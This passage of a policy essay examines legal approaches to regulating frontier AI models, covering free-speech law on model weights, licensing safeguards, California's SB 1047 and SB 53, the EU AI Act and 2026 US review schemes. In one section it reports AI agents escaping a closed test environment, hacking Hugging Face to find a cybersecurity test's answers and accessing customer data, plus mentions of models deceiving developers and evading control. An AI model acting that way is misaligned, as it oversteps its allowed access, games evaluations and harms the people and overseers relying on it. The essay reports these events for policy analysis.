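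The restriction also did lasting damage. To comply, companies built deliberately weak encryption into products for export, and much software still supported it after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use the weak encryption.

Restrictions on encryption show that limiting a general-purpose tool can hold it back and leave flaws that last for years. They are weaker evidence that the biology warning is wrong. Encryption may help a criminal escape conviction, whereas the biology warning concerns attacks that could kill thousands of people. Encryption also mostly protects its users, but nobody has shown that a published biology model would help defenders more than attackers.

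### A hydrogen bomb article and a law on bomb-making

American courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are legal bars imposed before something is published. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

Eight years later, in United States v. The Progressive, federal judge Robert Warren did stop a magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had relied on public sources and interviews. Warren reasoned much like a supporter of precaution. He wrote that wrongly ruling against the magazine would limit its freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

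The order lasted about six months. Other people worked out similar information, a newspaper in Wisconsin published some of it, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on it, so the decision has little force as precedent. The article did not lead to any known hydrogen bomb, but that doesn't show such articles are safe, because anyone building a hydrogen bomb also needs an ordinary nuclear bomb to set it off, and the material for that is very hard to obtain. The biology claim likewise depends on how hard the later steps of an attack are.

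Congress took a different approach to bomb-making instructions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill to restrict them. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any such instructions on the internet. The Justice Department advised in 1997 that a law would be more likely to be constitutional if it required a guilty state of mind. The law passed in 1999 applies only to people who intend their instructions to help commit a violent federal crime, or who know that the person they are teaching plans one.

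The 1999 law also covers instructions for biological weapons, but it would rarely apply to a developer who publishes weights, because the developer would usually not intend an attack and would not know which of perhaps millions of users was planning one. Supporters of the approval rule can fairly call this a gap. Opponents can reply that Congress left it deliberately to keep chemistry textbooks legal, even though a few readers might misuse them.

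### Whether weights and outputs are speech

If weights are not speech, the developer has a much weaker case against the approval rule. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, an essay about SB 1047, adds that no human writes the weights or can read them. Unlike with encryption code, a reader would learn almost nothing from a model's weights, and printing a trillion of them at 1,000 a page would take a billion pages.

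Lower courts have tended to ask whether code communicates with people. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2001 ruling that looked at a program's capacity "for conveying information to a human being". It also cites a 2026 ruling in a case brought by Defense Distributed, a group that publishes files for 3D-printed guns. That ruling protects code only if it involves the communication of ideas. Raw weights seem unlikely to pass such a test.

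A second essay in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models have a good claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. Restrictions on them would then face strict scrutiny. One could add that a film on a disc is also unreadable without a machine, and few people would think that allows a government to ban it. The comparison is limited, though, because a developer does not choose a model's answers the way a director chooses what an audience will see.

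The same disagreement exists about outputs. Lawfare's essay on SB 1047 argues that they are not protected speech, because developers design these systems to be able to produce nearly any statement, including many that neither the developer nor the user believes. The law professor Salib also concludes that outputs are not protected speech, but would give them some of the weaker protection that courts give to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. TechFreedom argues for full protection.

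In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a Florida mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters, killed himself. The company asked a federal judge to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She refused, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it. According to TechFreedom, the parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* reports that, in 2024 cases about how social media platforms choose what to show, almost every Supreme Court justice was also sceptical that decisions made with AI tools count as protected speech.

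Much of the case for regulation depends on distinguishing what model weights do from what they express. Lawfare's essay on SB 1047 argues that a safety law targets only what weights do, just as a ban on fires during a drought may stop protesters from burning effigies without targeting their message. This argument is persuasive for a model that breaks into computers by itself. It is weaker for biology, where the danger depends on a person reading and understanding what the model tells them. The same words in a textbook would usually be protected speech, so a court could accept that weights are a tool and still conclude that the approval rule restricts the tool because of the information people can get from it.

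The essay also concedes that a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government would be unconstitutional, and that a safety law might be too if officials rejected every application unread or set a standard they knew nobody could meet.

### Safeguards for a licensing system

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that nobody knows whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should have First Amendment protections anyway. This seems right. The protections would help the system survive if a court later decided that weights are speech, and would limit abuse of the licensing power even if no court did.

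The best-known protections come from Freedman v. Maryland (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it, and a court convicted him. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of how the system worked. It required three safeguards:

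- The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time.
- A court must reach a decision promptly, and any ban before then may last only long enough to keep matters as they are.
- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.

In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Court set specific deadlines, giving customs officials 14 days to go to court and judges 60 days to decide. In Bernstein's case, the 1999 opinion held that encryption licensing failed the Freedman test, partly because applications sent to the president had no deadline.

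The American order of June 2026 on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had none of these safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later, as DW reported, but no rule required it to act that quickly. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) reports that, as of October, the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing new models.

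Secrecy makes it hard to tell a security measure from a punishment. EFF points out that the Pentagon had earlier declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked that designation. EFF wasn't sure whether the June order was another punishment or a mistake. An office with the power to approve models could also favour friendly companies, unless it had to apply published standards and defend its refusals before a judge.

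Courts might not require every Freedman safeguard for the approval rule. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in Chicago's parks did not need those safeguards, because officials did not look at what anyone planned to say. An office that measured only whether a model helps people complete laboratory tasks could argue that its review was similar, but that argument would be harder to make if the office read the model's answers and objected to the information in them.

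### The European test

European judges spend less time on whether something is speech. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1990 that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content, so the article would probably apply to a published model. The harder question is whether the government can justify the restriction. The restriction must have a clear basis in law and a legitimate aim, such as public safety, and it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate. In practice, judges ask whether it would work, whether a milder measure would do, and whether the gain justifies the burden on expression.

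The European Court of Human Rights has been wary of measures that block a general-purpose tool to stop one bad use. In Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey (2012), Turkish courts had blocked all of Google Sites, a website-hosting service, because one page allegedly insulted the memory of the country's founder. A doctoral student who lost access to his academic site took the case to the European court and won.

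European human rights law also considers whether restricted information is already available elsewhere. In the 1980s, English courts barred newspapers from printing material from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights said in 1991 that prior restraints can be lawful but call for "the most careful scrutiny". It accepted the ban until the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, when anyone could buy a copy abroad.

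The Netherlands has already required government approval for a biology paper. In 2012 the virologist Ron Fouchier had to obtain an export licence before sending a journal his study of how bird flu might spread between mammals. He got the licence and the journal published the study, but he challenged the requirement in court. A court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether requiring such a licence is lawful.

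In Britain, human rights have recently served mainly as an argument for regulating AI. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI law and a single regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), notes that British regulators have no power to test AI systems before release or to block them. The committee wants to require prior approval for systems with a high risk of violating human rights. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the committee would go further for the most powerful systems and prohibit developing any that risk very serious harm, including those that could evade human control.

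The committee said regulation should be proportionate to the risk, and it concentrated on equality, privacy and the right to a remedy. That focus suits AI that helps decide who gets a job or a benefit, where the state's main task is to protect people from somebody else's system. It suits the approval rule less well, because that rule would protect some people by limiting what others can publish and read.

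### Where the approval rule is weakest

| Test | What the government would have to show | Likely result for the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | A direct causal link to the harm, and no way of preventing it that restricts less speech | Fails, because laboratory evidence is ambiguous and screening DNA orders restricts less speech |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A real harm that the rule would directly reduce | Could pass for a model clearly better than those already published |
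| Freedman safeguards | Short deadlines, prompt court review, and proof from the censor | Fails as drafted |
| European proportionality | A pressing need, a measure that works, no milder alternative, and a fair balance | Uncertain, since users keep the hosted model but attackers may find another |

The evidence would matter most under strict scrutiny. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI models did no better than novices without them at completing the core tasks. Results on written tests were much stronger, but those tests, like California's studies, measured something other than the feared harm. Under the more deferential approach of the TikTok case, the written tests might be enough to support a reasonable prediction if judges treated the rule as a matter of national security.

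The rule's poor fit would be a problem under every test. The rule doesn't cover hosted models, although most novices in Zhang and colleagues' study had little difficulty getting sensitive information from them. It would also restrict new models that are no better than the 13 open ones in Reflection AI's comparison. As with *Spycatcher*, it is hard to justify suppressing what people can already get elsewhere. The government could partly fix this by requiring approval only for models that do substantially better in tests than any already in circulation.

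The rule is weakest on the burden of proof. It would require developers to prove that their models are safe, whereas Freedman requires the government to prove its case. When the evidence is thin, the outcome depends largely on who bears that burden. A government that had to prove danger with a trial as small as the one in 2025 would fail almost two times out of three, even if the model doubled novices' odds of success. A developer who had to prove safety with the 2025 trial would fail too, because the trial's results were also compatible with a doubling.

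Supporters of precaution might answer that published weights cannot be recalled, while a developer can always publish later. That is a good reason for a short delay, which Freedman allows, but a weaker one for an open-ended delay. Other developers may publish something comparable within months, so a model held back for a year awaiting approval may no longer be worth publishing.

The government could accept the burden of proof without having to prove that a catastrophe is likely. It would have to prove a smaller claim, for instance that the new model doubles novices' success at harmless stand-in tasks. It could then argue, as in Holder, that judges should defer to its prediction about the remaining steps to a catastrophe. It would need a much larger trial than the one in 2025, and it would need to start early, because that trial took eight weeks and the deadlines from the 1971 case add up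 to 74 days.

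## Starting with rules that produce evidence

The approval rule is weak in court partly because the government has little evidence about what new models can do. Casper and colleagues think such a government should begin by requiring developers to produce evidence. They distinguish restrictive rules, which limit what developers may do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a restrictive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule.

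A government that understands little about a risk has more reason to hold back from restricting an activity than from requiring companies to report on it. If it restricts a harmless activity by mistake, the public loses whatever that activity would have produced. A needless reporting duty makes some companies fill in forms they could have skipped, but it also supplies the information that the government lacked, which was the reason to wait.

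The break-even formula gives some support for starting with rules that produce evidence. Suppose process rules cost $100 million a year, one-hundredth of the approval rule's hypothetical cost. At a 0.5% yearly chance of catastrophe, the process rules break even if they remove 0.2% of the risk, while the approval rule has to remove 20%.

But a process rule reduces risk only if somebody acts on the evidence it produces. The two kinds of rule also overlap. For example, a rule that a company must follow its own safety plan can stop a release if the plan forbids releasing a model that fails a test.

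### What developers would have to reveal

Casper and colleagues list 15 things a government could set up or require without first proving any particular danger. They fall into groups according to what people would learn from them.

| What people would learn | Measures |
|---|---|
| Which models exist and how large they are | Registration, basic facts and intended uses, computing power used |
| What developers know about the dangers | Internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks |
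| Whether defences exist | Descriptions of security measures and of shutdown procedures |
| What happens in use | Monitoring reports after release, incident reports, labels on AI-made content |
| Whether the documents are true and adequate | Publication, with a full version for the government; protection for whistleblowers; courts that compare one developer's documents with another's |
| What the evidence means | A government institute that studies risks and tests systems |

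Most items on the list are paperwork requirements, and Casper and colleagues defend that choice. Lawyers often advise developers not to write dangers down. If developers had to do so anyway, and a court or the public could read what they wrote, a company with careless practices would look worse than its competitors.

Casper and colleagues answer two objections to rules that produce evidence. The first is cost, and they reply that the leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding items, such as risk assessments. The second is that the reports will lead to restrictions later. They accept that this could happen, but say it would be because the information had persuaded legislators.

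They also count it as an advantage that the measures do not depend on any particular risk, since people who disagree about the danger can still support them. The drawback is that a general duty to assess risks does not oblige anyone to run the large trial needed to test the biology claim.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has tried both kinds of rule. SB 1047, which its legislature passed in 2024, combined process duties with a restriction. The bill would have barred developers of the largest models from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. According to LegiPlex, a legislative database, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have asked for the unredacted report.

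Pho (2026) recounts in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening against a state bill. In a letter led by Zoe Lofgren, they objected that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", though he did not claim that the state should wait for a catastrophe. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

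The veto blocked the audits and incident reports along with the ban on risky releases. Lofgren and Newsom objected that evidence was missing. That was a reasonable argument against the ban but a poor one against the audits and reports, which would have produced some of that evidence.

Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended an approach called "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and outsiders would check them. Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law based partly on the report, exactly a year after the veto.

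SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). When they release a model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

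| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Outside audits | Every year | None required |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | No such duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
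| Oversight | A new state board | The existing Office of Emergency Services receives reports |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits, starting after a delay so that enough auditors could set up in business. The legislature dropped the audit requirement. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed whistleblower protections. The final law mainly protects employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on other laws.

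Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) describes the law, SB 53, as transparency and incident reporting "without substantive safety mandates". Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

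One detail in SB 53 deals rather well with the problem of marginal risk. The law disregards information only if people can already get it in much the same form from something other than a general AI model. A developer therefore cannot excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that 13 others would give the same answers.

### What the first year revealed

SB 53's first year produced published frameworks and risk summaries, but very little information about incidents. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first incident summary as due on 1 January 2027, so the public still had no official count in early December 2026.

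The law did not cover the most important incident of the year. In July, OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. State lawyers later alleged that about 700 AI agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

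According to Pho, the state found that the hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a report. Under the law's definitions, loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. A model's deception of its developer can count even if nobody is hurt, but not if it happens during a test designed to provoke it. The law therefore doesn't require reports of most near misses, which could warn people before a catastrophe.

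OpenAI published a report on the hack in August. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 16 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI. The complaint alleges that the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory had found, and that it had been open about its efforts to fix it (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

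The state based the case on its unfair competition and public nuisance laws and had served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. The larger count therefore came from an ordinary investigation, in which a company must answer the questions it is asked, whereas under SB 53 the company largely decides what its reports cover.

The published frameworks have been more useful, because outsiders can compare them with what companies do. In May OpenAI promised to rate each new model's risk in four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, found that the company then released three models without publishing the ratings, and alleged three violations of SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The company had assessed the two main releases under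 another of its own frameworks, but according to the Midas Project that framework does not cover loss of control.

Whoever is right, the case shows that a law holding companies to their own words gives them a reason to be vague. A company that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been safe from this complaint.

Newsom's position has changed as the incidents have accumulated. In September he ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the recommendations that followed. Under them, the state could set safety standards, order an emergency shutdown, and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They would also require independent testing throughout a model's development and widen incident reporting. Several of these proposals revive parts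 of SB 1047, and some go further.

Casper and colleagues expected roughly this sequence, in which information persuades officials to go further, and opponents of reporting rules feared it. But only part of the information came from SB 53.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. California's SB 53 nevertheless remained in force through 2026, and New York and Illinois adopted similar frameworks. Under SB 53, California can also let developers meet an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's.

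### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act goes further than SB 53. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as carrying systemic risk. Developers of these models, including those who publish the weights, must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

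A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess: loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI used the same four categories in the framework it published for California. The code also calls for outside evaluators to test most new models, and it gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. An incident like the Hugging Face hack would probably fit that category more easily than SB 53's definitions.

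The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models itself, and order companies to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the limit is €600 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it will use them well.

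### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

Both laws use computing power to decide which models to cover, although it doesn't measure danger directly. A small model trained on biological data might help an attacker more than a much larger one trained mainly to write advertisements. Developers also keep finding ways to achieve the same ability with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models it was meant to cover.

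The main advantage of computing power as a measure is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would take about 290 days to reach California's threshold and 29 days to reach Europe's. A project of that size needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders can check. Tests of biological ability can't be run until the model exists, and few governments can yet run them well. Casper and colleagues think computing power or cost may be the only workable measure until governments can.

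A threshold needs to be more accurate when the rules for models above it are stricter. Mistakenly including a harmless model only creates extra paperwork if the rule requires registration, but it deprives everyone who would have used the model if the rule bans publication. A government could reasonably use computing power to decide who must test for biological ability, and use the test results to decide anything more serious.

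SB 53's threshold may go out of date, so by January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. The department has to consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. But only the legislature can change the definitions, and that may take longer than developers need to find a way around the old threshold.

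### Watching first

Others want observation to come before restriction for a different reason. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors, reserved its high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. It proposed four milestones, including a classification of AI risks and research on how much AI adds to each risk. Casper and colleagues, who also criticised its authors' company ties, reply that nobody could object to these milestones or tell when researchers had reached them. For example, a database of AI risks already existed, and it might or might not count as the first milestone.

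*Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), by the engineer who blogs as prof serious, warns that a restriction can perpetuate itself. Uncertainty justifies the restriction, which prevents the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty, so the restriction stays. Rules can also shape a technology while it is young, and repealing a rule later may be easier than undoing its technical effects. For example, weak encryption survived for years after America relaxed its export controls.

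But this circularity can be avoided if research continues during the restriction, as it did with recombinant DNA. The approval rule would have to allow that research.

Instead of early restrictions, prof serious proposes an observatory. Its staff would have access to data on how people use AI, collect reports of incidents and near misses, and hear from people affected by AI. They would pass their findings to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Those bodies could act on tests and near misses before anyone suffered harm, and a good laboratory trial might be enough to justify action. The proposal is therefore less permissive than the warning against "speculative harms" suggests.

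An observatory also needs process rules, because developers are unlikely to hand over embarrassing data voluntarily, as the gap between OpenAI's public and private counts suggests. The camps nearly agree on this. The 2024 article called for registration, testing, monitoring and incident reports, although without giving regulators a specific role, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may justify postponing a restriction. People have also moved between the camps. Bommasani helped to lead the report behind SB 53, and Alondra Nelson, who also co-wrote the 2024 article, was one of four experts who advised on California's much stricter proposals of November 2026.

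They still disagree about compulsion and about how much evidence a restriction needs. Open weights are also a problem for any plan to watch first and act quickly, because nobody can recall them. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk summary on the day it releases a model, so if the weights are open, the state could learn of a danger when it is already too late to prevent it. A government that wants to be able to prevent such a danger needs the results before the release.

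### What readers of a redacted report can learn

The best test of disclosure so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the possibility that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and question framing. Enforcing SB 53 would not have exposed this problem, because the law sets no particular standards for what developers disclose, as a later California State Assembly analysis points out.

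In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. There, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

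METR published its own findings in November, after getting unusually broad access to internal data. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone would have had little reason to suspect this.

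Readers cannot check METR's reasoning, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it.

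Anthropic's reason for the redactions deserves some weight, because if rapid automation of AI research is dangerous, publicly describing how to achieve it could make matters worse. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives. Not every assessment has this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents going rogue inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

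METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, which is much better than saying nothing. SB 53 has a similar rule for the documents it requires. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Officials do not automatically receive that version. Casper and colleagues propose publishing a redacted copy and giving the authorities the complete one. This seems better, provided the authorities employ people who can understand the complete copy and keep it secure.

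### How these rules can fail

Companies can comply with a reporting law without the government learning anything from it. One sign of this is that nobody reads the reports. The Midas Project spotted OpenAI's missing risk ratings by comparing two sets of public documents, which a state official could also have done. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi (2026) lists which incident reports to review first among the choices California still has to get right. A legislature could ask each year which decisions the reports had changed. If they had changed none for several years, it should rewrite or drop the reporting requirement.

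Companies also choose the tests for their own models. SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a developer can choose an agreeable evaluator. Consistently reassuring results would therefore be weak evidence of safety. Regulators could require a few common tests, such as the comparison of novices with and without a new model, and let developers add their own. Regulators would have to replace the common tests often, because developers can train models to do well on a familiar test.

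Compliance costs can also burden small companies more than large ones. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, 1% for one with $500 million, and half the revenue of a start-up with $10 million. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because developers below its revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts about a model and report critical incidents. The November proposals call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". Those standards could strengthen the large developers whose conduct prompted them, unless California scales the requirements to a company's size.

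## Deciding on approval before release and when it should end

Tests and reports can show that a model is dangerous, but somebody needs the power to stop its release. If the model's weights will be open, that power is useful only before they are published. Governments can set up this power in several ways, which differ mainly in who has to prove what.

### Who must prove what

| Arrangement | Who must prove what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
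|---|---|---|
| Review | The developer gives officials access to the model and proves nothing | The developer may publish |
| Review with a power to block | The government must show that the model is dangerous | The developer may publish |
| Licence | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | The developer may not publish |
| Ban | Anyone who wants to publish must persuade the legislature to lift it | Nobody may publish |

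The last column probably matters most, because the evidence about a new model is often inconclusive. The 2025 laboratory trial, for instance, could prove neither danger nor safety. On that evidence, a government with only the power to block publication could not have done so, whereas a licence requirement would have kept the developer from publishing.

Deadlines can blur these distinctions. If developers may publish whenever the licensing office is late, an office with too few staff ends up reviewing models without being able to stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed American scheme, which it says would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Without a deadline, however, the same office can block a model by not reviewing it.

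### How American policy changed in 2026

At the start of 2026, the Trump administration mostly dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), this changed after Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had unprecedented hacking ability. A draft executive order in May provided for a 90-day government review before release, but the administration abandoned it.

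On 2 June President Trump instead signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

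NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" but created a government benchmark for when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need. That benchmark would not help with the approval rule, because it measures hacking, not biology. Thirty days would also be too short for a trial like the one in 2025, which took eight weeks. The 90 days in the May draft would have been enough if researchers had recruited the participants in advance.

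In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* listed the gaps a voluntary scheme could leave. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models on government computers would also give hackers a new target.

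Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme soon stopped being voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

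In early August, the government finished its framework for reviewing models. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Conner concludes that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He calls the programme "voluntary" in name only, because a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will find it hard to refuse a request. He also worries about favouritism, since an administration could, for example, secretly count one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the other's.

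People with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the result as, in practice, an involuntary approval system. The think tank had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) notes that until GPT-5.6, nobody knew whether the government was singling out Anthropic.

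OpenAI agreed to the delay, which lasted only twelve days, and nobody has tested what would happen if a company refused. The licensing label still seems right about the effect, but it makes the procedure sound somewhat better than it was, because licence applicants can normally read the standard they have to meet.

The legal basis is also weak. Just Security argues that the president could have lawfully created a licensing system only under a new law from Congress or an existing one, which the order does not use. Bullock considers the export controls legally doubtful and imposed without due process. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on release could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

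Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model. He wants that power to come with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president, and he wants the same protections for open-weight models.

### Three bills before Congress

Congress had already considered a licence in a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. Developers could not have put an advanced AI system on the market until it met safety criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill's text on Congress.wiki also gave the department 360 days to recommend permanent rules based on the programme's findings. Linking the restriction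 to research was sensible, although the recommendation would not have ended the restriction.

By early December 2026 there were three more serious proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

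| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
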